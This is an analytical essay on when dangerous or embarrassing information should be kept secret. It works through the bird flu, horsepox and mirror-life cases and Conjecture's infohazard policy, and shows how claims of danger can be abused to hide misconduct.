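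Suppose that vaccine researchers would save 150 lives with the finding. On the middle estimate of 100 deaths, publication would save a net 50 lives. But if the assessor thinks that 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths are equally likely, the average is 370, and publication would lead to a net loss of 220 lives. The average is so high because the middle estimate could be too low by 900 deaths but too high by no more than 100. Lewis and colleagues likewise say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has larger consequences than overestimating it.

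They add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. Suppose an outside expert could read the finding in confidence and say which of the three figures was right. The laboratory could then publish in the two milder cases, saving a net 140 or 50 lives, and withhold in the worst one. On average, this would save about 63 more lives than withholding without asking. So the laboratory should usually get a second opinion before deciding whether to publish.

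Caution is not always the right choice. If the assessor has good reason to give 10 deaths a 90% chance, 100 deaths a 9% chance and 1,000 deaths a 1% chance, the average falls to 28, and the laboratory should publish. The assessor has to supply those probabilities, but the calculation can show which guess the decision depends on.

This arithmetic is unnecessary for a trade secret or a concealed misconduct report. Nobody can use a cheaper industrial enzyme to start an epidemic, so Δ*p* is practically zero, and a tenfold error leaves it practically zero. The investigator's report doesn't give anybody the means to cause a catastrophe either, and people who read it can avoid working for the director. That protective benefit makes *H* negative, which favours disclosure, although it would be odd to express the benefit in lives.

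Managers who arrive at a large danger figure for the report have probably counted the donors who would leave, and lost donations don't belong in Δ*p*. (If one document contains several kinds of information, the assessor has to estimate each part separately.)

### Four strict conditions for AI ideas

AI researchers face a similar decision about ideas that might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Beren Millidge came into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems safe, fairly convinced that people should keep such ideas secret. Experience changed his mind. He would now let researchers call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets four conditions:

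- It substantially advances capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community does not already reasonably know about it.
- It has no implications for safety and concerns capabilities alone.

Millidge says that he has often heard people describe an idea of theirs as "super infohazardous", only to learn later that they had reinvented something public for several years, with very mixed evidence that it worked. He thinks this happens because someone who believes an idea is dangerous doesn't plan to pursue it, and so sees little point in a tedious literature search. Even a real gap in the literature may only mark the place where several doctoral students tried the idea, failed and published nothing. His post begins with a disclaimer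 that true infohazards exist, and he would not in general share a new technique that made training a hundred times faster. (He also thinks that people abuse the label, which is a separate problem.)

A more cautious assessor would take Millidge's advice about the literature search and agree that most untested ideas fail. But she would reject the demand for proof at scale, because proving that a dangerous idea works requires somebody to build the dangerous thing. In biology, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) gives nearly the opposite advice, to take as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard, because a practical demonstration can make the information more dangerous than the theory was. An untested idea with a 5% chance of working carries 5% of the danger of a proven one, which may still be too much. Millidge could fairly reply that people who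 never test their fears never learn how often they are wrong. A small experiment or a confidential review would provide some of that feedback, though less than publication would.

She would also reject the condition that the idea must have no bearing on safety. Lewis and colleagues observe that much biological information is to some degree "dual use", meaning that people can use it for good or ill. The laboratory's pathogen method would fail Millidge's condition simply because vaccine researchers could learn from it. It makes more sense to subtract the protective benefit from the danger than to treat any benefit as sufficient reason to publish.

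His condition about what the community knows is more reasonable in AI than it would be in biology. An insight into training very large models mostly helps people who own enough computers to use it, and those people read the literature. But a trick for getting an existing model to help with a crime could be useful to anyone, so a cautious assessor would want to know how many criminals have heard of it.

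The comparison with NeurIPS papers sets a low bar, since by definition half of the conference's papers clear it. It also measures progress, which is only loosely connected with danger. A trick that helps someone misuse a model without making it more capable would not meet the condition.

### Bird flu, 2011–12

In 2011 two laboratories were preparing to publish experiments on H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 860 confirmed human cases from 2003 to early 2018, 454 of them fatal. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model how flu spreads between humans.

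The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. It recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research. The recommendation was not binding. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) quotes Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, which was considering Kawaoka's paper. He recognised the motive for the restrictions but considered the full details of such research essential for public health.

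Three months later the board reversed itself, after reading revised manuscripts, talking to the scientists and seeing non-public data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reported that the NIH's director accepted the advice on 20 April.

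The majority of 12 and the minority of 6 disagreed about what the revised papers would newly enable a harmful person to do. The majority thought the papers would not allow misuse in the near term, because the mutations they described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's mutations apparently did produce such a virus.

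They also disagreed about how much protection the data would offer. The majority expected it to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that watching for the laboratory's mutations might distract officials from more important ones in nature. In the formula, the minority's estimate of Δ*p* was higher and its estimate of *B* was lower. Scientists can investigate the facts behind both disagreements, so the board at least knew what further evidence would help.

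Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so by December the general idea was public and the board could only hope to protect the details. Its plan also depended on a secure way to give those details to researchers who needed them. The government was still working on one in December, and in March the board still described it as a critical need. Without it, keeping the details from criminals also meant keeping them from flu scientists, which made secrecy more harmful.

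Concern for reputation seems unlikely to have been behind the talk of danger. Neither team was asking for secrecy, and the board eventually treated two competing laboratories differently because of what their papers contained. The majority also feared that if other countries saw the United States as withholding useful health information, this would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. That loss belongs in the estimate, even though the argument sounds like a concern about image.

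Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors here, because publication might help a terrorist while secrecy might let a natural epidemic go unnoticed. The 2023 editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* describes the controversy among experts as one that "was never resolved".

### Horsepox, 2018

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper on how they made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it. Hardly anyone is immune to smallpox today. The journal *PLOS Pathogens* later invited four opposing opinions about the paper, and *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) introduced them. The contributors disagreed about almost every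 question in the procedure.

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, argued that they had revealed little. They wrote that talented scientists "do not need a blueprint" to find what is already in published work, and that anyone else would lack the training, insider knowledge and facilities. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, thought the worry was valid but saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return. He was the academic editor of the original paper, so he was also defending his own decision.

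Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, disagreed. He wrote that a team determined to make smallpox would find the paper useful because it described how the scientists had dealt with the difficulties. He quoted the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who said the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". Other virologists had not thought it a major advance, but Inglesby replied that it was still unwise to put the full details in one place. His argument seems stronger. If the work is as difficult as Noyce and Evans say, an account of how they succeeded would help the next team.

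Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, pointed out that synthetic biologists already knew such viruses were within reach, but most other people would never have made the connection if news articles about horsepox hadn't spelled it out. Public criticism of the horsepox paper may have made this worse. Lewis and colleagues warn that bad actors learn which approaches experts fear most from a loud dispute over whether to release something.

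The main protective benefit was supposed to be a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker. Even if the vaccine had been excellent, the lives it saved would count towards *B* only if saving them depended on the disclosure. Inglesby pointed out that nobody had to publish the synthesis process in order to study the virus as a vaccine, and Esvelt suggested that the researchers might have reported how well the vaccine worked without mentioning where the virus came from. Noyce and Evans also had in mind that better tools for engineering viruses might one day help against cancer or malaria. That benefit could be large, but it is hard to say how much of it depended on this paper.

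Noyce and Evans called the risk "clear, if unquantifiable". DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, used the case to discuss how hard such forecasts are, and nobody has a reliable figure. An assessor can still estimate a range. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the paper raised the chance of an epidemic that kills 300 million people by between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, which comes to between 3 and 30 expected deaths. If publishing the method would save nobody in particular, even 3 expected deaths are a reason to leave it out. On the published arguments, it seems the researchers should have withheld the detailed method but could have reported the vaccine results.

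The virus would have been just as dangerous if a rival had published the paper, so the critics' worry was evidently not about anyone's reputation. But according to Koblentz, the project also had modest funding from a biotech firm, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which announced that it was developing a vaccine from the virus. An organisation that would gain from silence can exaggerate a danger, and one that would gain from going ahead can underestimate it. People in the second position should ask whether they would think the paper safe to publish if a competitor had written it.

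### Mirror life, 2024

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned the public about mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same hand for each type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand throughout. Immune systems and natural predators rely on the normal shapes, so they might largely fail to recognise or stop it, and it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. The 38 scientists who signed the article recommended that nobody create one, even with safeguards.

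This is clearly a catastrophic danger, so a simple rule of hiding dangerous ideas would have kept the warning secret. Yet Esvelt and Inglesby, two of the critics of the horsepox paper, signed the warning, as did Endy. The procedure helps explain how someone could consistently criticise the horsepox paper and sign the warning.

A malicious reader could do very little with the warning in 2024. Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Careless people were a greater concern. Some researchers had already begun early work towards mirror organisms out of curiosity or for plausible applications, and the group that signed the warning included people who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Secrecy would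 not have concealed the basic idea, because other writers had already discussed the dangers, although nobody had analysed them thoroughly.

Funders, governments and scientists choosing projects could use the warning for protection. There were too many of them, too scattered, for anyone to brief in private, and they could not avoid a danger they had not heard of. Mark Davis, one of the signatories, told Stanford University (2024) that by thinking about the problem now, "we can prevent that future completely". They would also give up little by avoiding the danger. Adamala and colleagues found the foreseeable benefits limited and wanted related research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because it might lead to new medicines.

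In this case the warning could help cause or help prevent the same catastrophe, so the assessor only has to judge which effect on its probability is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the warning raises the chance that a malicious group eventually releases mirror bacteria by one in 100,000, but lowers the chance that well-meaning scientists create them and lose control by one in 1,000. The warning then reduces the overall risk, whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone.

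That judgement could be wrong. To explain why the danger is remote, the signatories had to analyse the technical barriers and how progress might weaken them, and a patient adversary could use that analysis as a list of problems to solve. They could have issued a shorter warning that named the danger and said less about the barriers, but other scientists would then have found it harder to check their reasoning. Most of the signatories had begun as sceptics, so they had reason to want that check, and they asked for contrary evidence.

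Asking the question about rivals turns up no sign of self-interest. The organism would be just as dangerous in anyone's laboratory, and the researchers who had hoped to make one were arguing against doing so.

Some of the warning's intended audience responded. According to ECOticias, an environmental news site, scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and later in Manchester to discuss the hazards and how to govern the research. The site also reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. It is too early to know whether this will stop anyone from making one. Whether it is safe to publish further papers may change as the techniques become cheaper. A detailed paper on one of the remaining barriers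 might be harmless now and dangerous in 2040, so a laboratory that writes one should assess it afresh, even though it was right to publish the warning.

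## Secrecy rules that fit a catastrophic hazard

Once the laboratory has decided that its pathogen method is too dangerous to publish, it needs rules about who may know the method, who may tell others, and what happens if somebody leaks it. Few organisations have published such rules, but Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on AI alignment, posted its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022, partly so that outsiders could hold it to the policy and partly in the hope that someone would write a better one.

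### What Conjecture wanted to hide

Conjecture feared discoveries that would hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It limited the policy to information about AGI capabilities and stated that the rules were about infohazards, "not PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc." The company would have to extend the scope explicitly to hide anything else. A manager who wanted to keep an embarrassing memo secret would therefore have to propose a change to a document that all employees could read and the whole team discussed every quarter.

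Conjecture's policy gives five examples of presumptive infohazards. Three are fairly obvious: code, a technique or a theory that lets people train neural networks faster. The other two are the fact that Conjecture has used a publicly known technique and the fact that it is interested in one. Conjecture wanted to keep these facts secret because they would draw outsiders' attention to the technique. Such attention hazards are where someone could most easily stretch the scope clause, since every company would rather its rivals didn't know what it was working on.

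Apart from these examples, the policy gives little guidance on what is dangerous. It mostly sets out procedures and leaves the judgement to the people who run them. The laboratory would still have to use its own four questions to assess each document.

### Levels, lists and a coordinator

Conjecture used three levels of disclosure. Staff could share secret information only with specific people, private information only with particular groups (such as everyone at Conjecture), and public information with anybody. The company advised staff to use the private level sparingly because group boundaries are unclear, and warned that making information public can't be undone.

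The levels normally applied to whole projects or code repositories, and only in exceptional cases to single ideas, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than of a hundred. If a scientist had to remember which of forty facts about the pathogen she could mention, she would eventually get one wrong. Applying secrecy to a whole project also keeps its harmless facts secret. Conjecture accepted this drawback, but let the members of a secret project agree in writing on a "whitelist" of facts they could share with a wider group. The laboratory might keep the whole project secret but whitelist the fact that it stores a dangerous virus, because the fire brigade ought to know that.

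Every secret project had an access list, which named everyone who knew about it. Conjecture admitted that such a list is slightly dangerous, since a thief could use it to find people to approach. But without one, nobody can check whether a colleague is allowed to hear something, or work out whom to ask after a leak. To add a person, a member first spoke to the project leader and then told the other members, who could object. An "infohazard coordinator" made the final decision, and could veto even a newcomer whom everyone else had accepted.

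Conjecture's coordinator was its chief executive, Connor Leahy, who knew every secret in the company. When a project began, he and its leader chose a secrecy level after considering what the project covered, what forms the information already existed in, and who knew or should know about it. Anyone could ask him to start a project as secret, and he needed a good reason to refuse. Staff could also ask him if they were unsure whether they could mention something.

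Conjecture's general rule was need to know. Staff could tell colleagues only that they worked on secret projects, and ideally nobody outside a project would know that it existed. Where possible, they were to discuss secret and private projects aloud rather than in messages or documents. Conjecture did not want them to lie about any of this. If asked directly, they were to say that the company had a policy of hiding certain things and explain why.

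Conjecture made it harder to release information than to lock it up:

- To move a project from secret to private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree.
- To make private information public, all the members had to agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve.
- To make a project secret, one person had to persuade the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader.

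The original post suggested four well-known alignment researchers as outside advisers, though Conjecture had not yet confirmed them. The laboratory's equivalents might be a virologist at another institute and a public health official with no role in its funding.

A deliberate leak meant immediate dismissal, for senior executives as well as interns. The coordinator had to decide whether a leak was deliberate in front of everyone who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, another founder would judge the case, possibly with outside reviewers. Conjecture treated mistakes much more leniently because it wanted to hear about them quickly. This seems wise, because a technician who leaves a page of the pathogen protocol on a train should report it within the hour, and she may not if she expects to lose her job.

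The company designed these rules to prevent accidental leaks and used separate, undisclosed security measures against spies. Much of its practical advice is therefore about carelessness. For example, it warned staff that an online document keeps deleted passages in its editing history. It also asked them not to confide in romantic partners, because everyone else on the list would then have to trust those partners too.

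Conjecture expected secrecy to be hard on people whose friends were mostly colleagues, and it thought lonely employees would be more likely to talk. It considered giving everybody some work they could discuss freely, or adding a trusted friend to the access list who would know only the outline of the project. It also told staff that access to a secret did not indicate status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz on the prestige of deeper secrets, and Kantrowitz would probably have doubted that a company can remove that prestige by telling staff it doesn't exist.

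### Is the policy still in force?

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version on the company's website, has nearly the same rules but omits the practical advice and the names of the proposed outside advisers. Its passage on violations still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above it, but the page has no such list. A team that wanted to publish would therefore need approval from outsiders the policy doesn't name.

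Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down, and left to become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The policy probably binds few people now, if any. But hazardous information can remain dangerous after the company that kept it shuts down, and neither version of the policy provides for a shutdown. The laboratory should decide, before it runs out of money, who would take charge of the pathogen method and its access list if it closed.

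### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture defended the access lists with a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that any one person keeps all the company's secrets, and *n* the number of people who know them. The probability that nobody leaks is

*P* = *pⁿ*

If 30 people know a secret, the chance that they all keep it is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. If only five people know, the figures are 95%, 77% and 59%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak.

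The formula assumes that people leak independently of one another, which is often untrue. If the only real danger is a burglar copying the one computer that holds everything, the chance that all 30 people keep the secret is the chance that the computer is safe. With 95% reliability, that is 95% rather than 21%. Most organisations fall somewhere between these two cases.

The formula also applies only if everyone is equally reliable. Suppose 29 people are each 99.9% reliable and one more has a 50% chance of talking. The chance that the secret survives is about 49%, whereas without that one person it would be 97%. Secrecy therefore depends heavily on who is on the list, as well as on how many people are on it.

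Nobody measured the 99%, 95% or 90% figures, and the calculation doesn't specify a period, although Conjecture said elsewhere in the post that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. The case for a short list doesn't depend on exact figures, because telling one more person cannot raise the chance that everybody keeps quiet unless it makes the others more careful. This is true even if one person's chance of leaking depends on whether others leak.

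A short list has drawbacks. Conjecture acknowledged that researchers do better work when they can ask many people questions, and that nearly all ideas are valuable only because they prompt other ideas. Five people are also less likely than 30 to notice a mistake in the pathogen method, including one about how dangerous it is.

### Why nobody should release it alone

The formula also applies to people who release information on purpose because they think it is safe. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can release information alone, it gets out as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it should. That person may well be wrong, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will make this mistake.

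Suppose that five scientists know the pathogen method and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each carefully and independently considers whether to publish, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any of them may publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The scientists can avoid this by deciding together, but they have to choose a voting rule, and a rule that prevents wrongful release can cause wrongful secrecy. Suppose that they are just as likely to make the opposite mistake, so that if publication would do more good than harm, each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The results are as follows:

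| Who must agree to publish | Chance of publishing something harmful | Chance of withholding something beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

For most decisions the majority vote is clearly the best, since it rarely goes wrong in either direction. Unanimity makes sense only if a wrongful release is far worse than wrongful secrecy. If publication is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, it must be about 47 times as bad. A method that could start a pandemic may well meet that threshold, but the enzyme process falls far short of it.

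The votes also need to be independent, which is hard to achieve among close colleagues. If all five learnt from the same textbook that a certain mutation is harmless, and the textbook is wrong, they will be unanimous and mistaken. This is a good reason for Conjecture's requirement of outside approval. The outsiders needn't be cleverer than the staff, as long as they tend to make different mistakes.

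A scientist who loses the vote can ask for another outside opinion or bring new evidence. If he publishes anyway, the group is back in the situation shown in the top row of the table.

### Delay, and one person who knows everything

In *Conjecture*, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) looked back on the company's first eight months. Readers had several objections to its secrecy policy. Ben Pace, who had refused to take down criticism of the CDC, called the policy "pretty thoughtful" but disagreed with some of it.

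One reader of the original post, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, worried that a secret project could be downgraded to private only with everyone's consent. He opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that has to move fast, and preferred to let one person decide, subject to a veto by some number of colleagues. He also expected outside advisers to take months over what should take days, and suggested that they promise in advance to answer within a month. He thought the coordinator should answer questions about sharing a private project on the same day, requests to add somebody to a secret project within two days, and requests to change a project's level within five working days.

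Another reader noticed that unanimity gets harder as a group grows. If each member has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake, at least one member will do so 27% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of ten. The reader preferred a rule that would be stricter for small groups than for large ones.

Conjecture considered some delay a useful feature of its process. In one of its examples, an employee at an informal gathering hears a clever idea related to her secret project from someone she may never meet again. She may find out how far that person has got, but she must not discuss her own project until she has gone through the process.

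That is reasonable when the employee just wants an interesting conversation, but less reasonable when a vaccine developer is waiting for the pathogen method during an outbreak, because people may die. Deadlines like those the Lightcone reader proposed would help, as long as a missed deadline sends the question to a deputy rather than automatically releasing the method.

The Lightcone reader also thought that at least two people should know all the secrets, because a chief executive who alone knows everything can't discuss the company's strategy as a whole with anyone. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, if both people are 99% reliable, adding the second lowers the chance of keeping the secrets only from 99% to 98%. The second person would also help if the chief executive died suddenly, since his appointed successor would inherit the right to know everything but might not know where to look.

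*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a June 2023 post by two anonymous writers, makes a more serious complaint about the same arrangement. The writers considered the policy fairly standard, similar to those of hedge funds and classified research projects, but thought it concentrated power in the chief executive even more than is usual at a technology company. Because only he could see everything, his staff could not properly judge the company's strategy or tell him where it was wrong. They might not even know whether they were adding to the AI risks they had joined to reduce. The writers weren't sure how serious this was in practice, because they didn't know how much the company kept from its staff.

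They also regretted that Conjecture had cited the policy while withholding details of its main research plan, which made the plan hard for outsiders to assess. They suggested that Conjecture publish more unless it had a concrete hazard in mind, in which case it could show the details to a few trusted researchers. The laboratory could likewise show its pathogen method to a few trusted researchers. A second person with full access protects against the coordinator's bad judgement only if she is willing to contradict him, and someone he can't dismiss will find that easier.

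By 2023, according to Conjecture, many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one.

### Can a few people keep a secret at all?

Some people think this effort is futile. *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a LessWrong post, starts from the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and infers that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everybody. It also claims that nothing can be all that dangerous once everyone knows how it works. On this view, a secret shared by a few protects nobody and only gives its holders a head start over everyone else. The post concludes that anyone who knows of a hazard and suspects that even one other person does too has a duty to broadcast it, after some process of responsible disclosure with their government.

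Secrets tend to come out. Suppose ten people know the pathogen method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any given year. The chance that it is still secret after ten years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With three people it would be 74%. These are poor odds for keeping the method secret for ever. The post mentions the difference between "permanently stable" and "stable for a long time", but says it probably matters more to other people. It matters a great deal for a pathogen, because ten years might be enough to develop a vaccine or to make dangerous DNA harder to order.

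A leak also doesn't reach everybody. If one of the ten confides in a friend, 11 people know the method, and it is still unknown to nearly everyone who would misuse it.

Making a hazard widely known can plausibly make people safer when they can fix it. A bank can repair a flaw in its software once it knows about it, but people who understand how a virus kills can still die of it. A commenter on the post distinguished hazards that people can mitigate from those that cause catastrophe whatever anyone does, and argued that nobody is clever enough to tell alone which kind they have found. The commenter favoured responsible disclosure, which for the laboratory would mean telling a health agency in confidence. The laboratory does not need to tell everyone else afterwards.

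Someone who sincerely holds the post's view would feel obliged to publish the pathogen method on learning that a colleague also knew it. The writer points out that such people have reason to hide their opinion if they want influence among people who believe in secrecy. The laboratory can ask new members of the access list whether they accept joint decisions, but they may not answer honestly, which is one more reason to keep the list short.

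### A misconduct complaint under the same rules

Suppose the laboratory copies Conjecture's rules but leaves out the scope clause, so that they apply to everything it considers sensitive. Its director, who is also its chief executive, becomes the coordinator. A technician then complains that the director has been bullying her.

When her manager opens a secret file, the director goes on the access list because he is the coordinator, and the coordinator is on every list. Accountability fails at this step, because the director learns who complained and whom she has told before anyone has investigated him. If her manager wants to add an outside lawyer, the director can veto it even if everyone else on the list agrees. Conjecture intended this veto for a coordinator with private information about the newcomer, but the director can always claim to have some.

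Even if the laboratory gave the file to a different coordinator, the director would still be fairly safe. Under need to know, the technician never learns that two former colleagues made the same complaint, so what may be a pattern looks like three separate quarrels. Because staff keep secrets out of writing, an investigator who arrives three years later has no dated record and can only compare the technician's memory with the director's. Both rules suit the pathogen method, because they limit what a thief can learn from any one person and leave no document to steal.

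Suppose the technician gives up on the laboratory and writes to a regulator. She has shared a secret deliberately, and the penalty for that is dismissal. Conjecture did promise that nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith. But the promise comes in a passage about honest mistakes, with an exception for particularly egregious sharing, and it isn't clear that it would cover a deliberate letter to an outside body. (The law may protect her whatever the laboratory's rules are, though she may not know that.)

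If the investigator upholds the complaint, everyone on the access list has to agree before the laboratory can publish the findings. The director can block publication as long as he is on the list.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't justify the board telling the technician that one employee shouldn't overrule everybody else. The argument assumes that everyone voting is honestly estimating the same danger, so that a lone dissenter is probably mistaken. If five board members would lose their positions in a scandal, they could be voting for silence to protect themselves, so their votes are very little evidence of whether the director bullied anyone.

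Conjecture's scope clause would have kept the complaint out of this system, but only if someone other than the coordinator decided what the clause covered. The company named a deputy to judge a chief executive who leaked an infohazard, but had no such rule for one who called something an infohazard when it wasn't. Two employees had volunteered to listen to staff who did not want to take their worries to the top executives. That was a sensible start, but the offer appeared in a part of the post that Conjecture marked as not policy, and the volunteers had no stated power to act on what they heard.

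### A dangerous method under an ordinary contract

The opposite mistake is to protect the pathogen method as if it were the enzyme process. Suppose the laboratory sends the method to a contractor who has signed its usual non-disclosure agreement. He promises to keep the information confidential for five years and to pay for any loss a breach causes the laboratory. The promise doesn't cover anything he works out for himself, and the laboratory can release him from it at any time.

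These terms suit the enzyme process, which will probably be worth much less in five years. The pathogen method will be just as deadly when the agreement expires, and perhaps easier to use if laboratory equipment has become cheaper. The laboratory's right to release the contractor from the agreement is also a problem. A new owner who cared only about revenue could sell the method to anyone, and the contract would give the people at risk no way to object.

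The worst part of the agreement is its remedy for a leak. Damages for leaking the enzyme process would depend on the laboratory's lost sales. If the contractor leaks the pathogen method, the laboratory may lose no sales, so he might owe it very little. Suppose the agreement instead sets a fixed penalty of £1 million, and the leak leads to a pandemic that kills 50 million people. The penalty would come to two pence per death, and it would go to the laboratory rather than to the victims' families.

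If the laboratory found out in time, a court might forbid the contractor to publish the method. But once the method is on the internet, an order to keep it confidential is useless, and a lawsuit could make matters worse by showing the world that the document is genuine and that the method probably works.

The threat of damages makes some people more careful. Conjecture asked its staff to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated its policy, and it relied on these together with access lists and the threat of dismissal. For the laboratory, too, a contract can only supplement rules that prevent leaks. The laboratory should send the contractor only the parts of the method his work requires and put his name on the access list. Any later release should require outsiders' approval.

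A strict access list also needs a procedure for giving outsiders access, which the board that reviewed the bird flu papers lacked. The laboratory could decide who may see which information before outside scientists ask for it. Anybody could learn that the danger exists, vetted health officials could learn which mutations to watch for, and a vaccine developer could receive the full method once the access group and an outside expert had approved. This would take some administrative work, but without it the laboratory may have to choose during an outbreak between telling everyone and telling no one.

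The rules in this table are starting points for the three kinds of information:

| | Catastrophic information hazard | Business confidence | Reputationally sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Withhold the dangerous details; share warnings and safe conclusions that help people protect themselves | Keep private if the owner wishes | Disclose established misconduct; let staff keep frank discussions and minor matters private |
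| Decision-maker | Everyone on the access list, plus a strong majority of independent experts | The owner | Someone with nothing to gain or lose, and never the person accused |
| Duration | Until a review finds that the danger has passed, with no automatic expiry | Until the owner publishes it, the contract ends or it loses its value | Until an investigator has finished, or until a fixed date |
| Record-keeping | A written access list and reasons for each decision; as few copies of the details as possible | Contracts, and evidence of reasonable steps to keep the secret | A full, dated record that the accused cannot alter |
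| Outside check | An expert who reads the material in confidence and whom the coordinator cannot dismiss | The courts, if a dispute arises | An independent investigator, and a regulator where the law provides one |

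## How claims of danger come to hide embarrassment

A laboratory director who wants to keep an investigator's embarrassing report in the safe can say that it contains something hazardous, and that explaining the hazard would spread it. This is easier than arguing that a scandal would lead to deaths. To prove him wrong, somebody would have to read the report, and he controls the safe. People also make false claims of danger in good faith, and secrecy makes those mistakes just as hard to discover.

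### Why it pays to call something dangerous

Beren Millidge proposed his four strict conditions for calling an AI idea hazardous because he had watched people in the AI alignment community overuse the label. He relies on personal observation and doesn't count cases or name the people and organisations involved, so his account doesn't show how common the problem is. But the incentives he describes would exist in any organisation that lets people label their own secrets.

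Someone who says her idea is too dangerous to share implies that she has powerful ideas and is responsible enough to keep them secret. Her colleagues can't dispute this because they haven't heard the idea, and she may not even have one. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can "short" a share, or bet that its price will fall. Such bets help to bring down the price of overpriced shares. Nobody can short an infohazard, so he expects people to overvalue them. He also imagines a party of socialist intellectuals who all claim to have billion-dollar business ideas but say they are too principled to start the businesses. Some of them may be telling the truth, but it would be unwise to assume so.

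Access to secrets also brings status. The people at the top of an organisation usually see the most secret material and decide what counts as hazardous. They can defend an odd decision by saying that the reasons for it are too dangerous to share. Millidge mostly assumes that everyone means well, but he warns that cynical people can exploit the same habits. They can stop staff from telling each other about a manager's behaviour, as happened to the technician whose former colleagues had made the same complaint. They can also threaten whistleblowers with dismissal for breaking the secrecy rules.

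Overclaiming danger sometimes has a downside, though Millidge thinks it has none. A scientist who withholds a good discovery gives up the credit for it, and perhaps a patent. But someone who withholds a worthless idea gives up nothing, and someone who withholds an embarrassing report is better off. People therefore lose least by withholding the information that least deserves protection.

A little algebra shows what would change this. Let *g* be what a person gains from a false claim of danger that nobody exposes, *c* what he loses if somebody does expose it, and *a* the chance that an independent reader checks the document. On average, the false claim pays if

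(1 − *a*)*g* > *ac*, which is the same as *a* < *g*/(*g* + *c*)

If nobody ever checks, *a* is zero and the claimant gains however severe the penalty is. If the penalty for exposure is three times what the claimant stood to gain, a one in four chance of a check is enough to remove the expected gain. But *c* is usually small, because a person whose claim turns out to be false can say that he was only being careful. If the penalty is only a quarter of what he stood to gain, the chance of a check has to be 80% to remove the expected gain.

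False claims of danger also make staff less careful with true ones. If the laboratory correctly labels ten documents as dangerous, and its managers put the same label on 50 embarrassing ones, only one label in six is accurate.

### A group that published little

Leverage Research, an American group founded in 2011, studied psychology while its members lived and worked in shared houses. Its core project broke up in 2019. Members believed they had made deep discoveries about how people think, but they had published very little.

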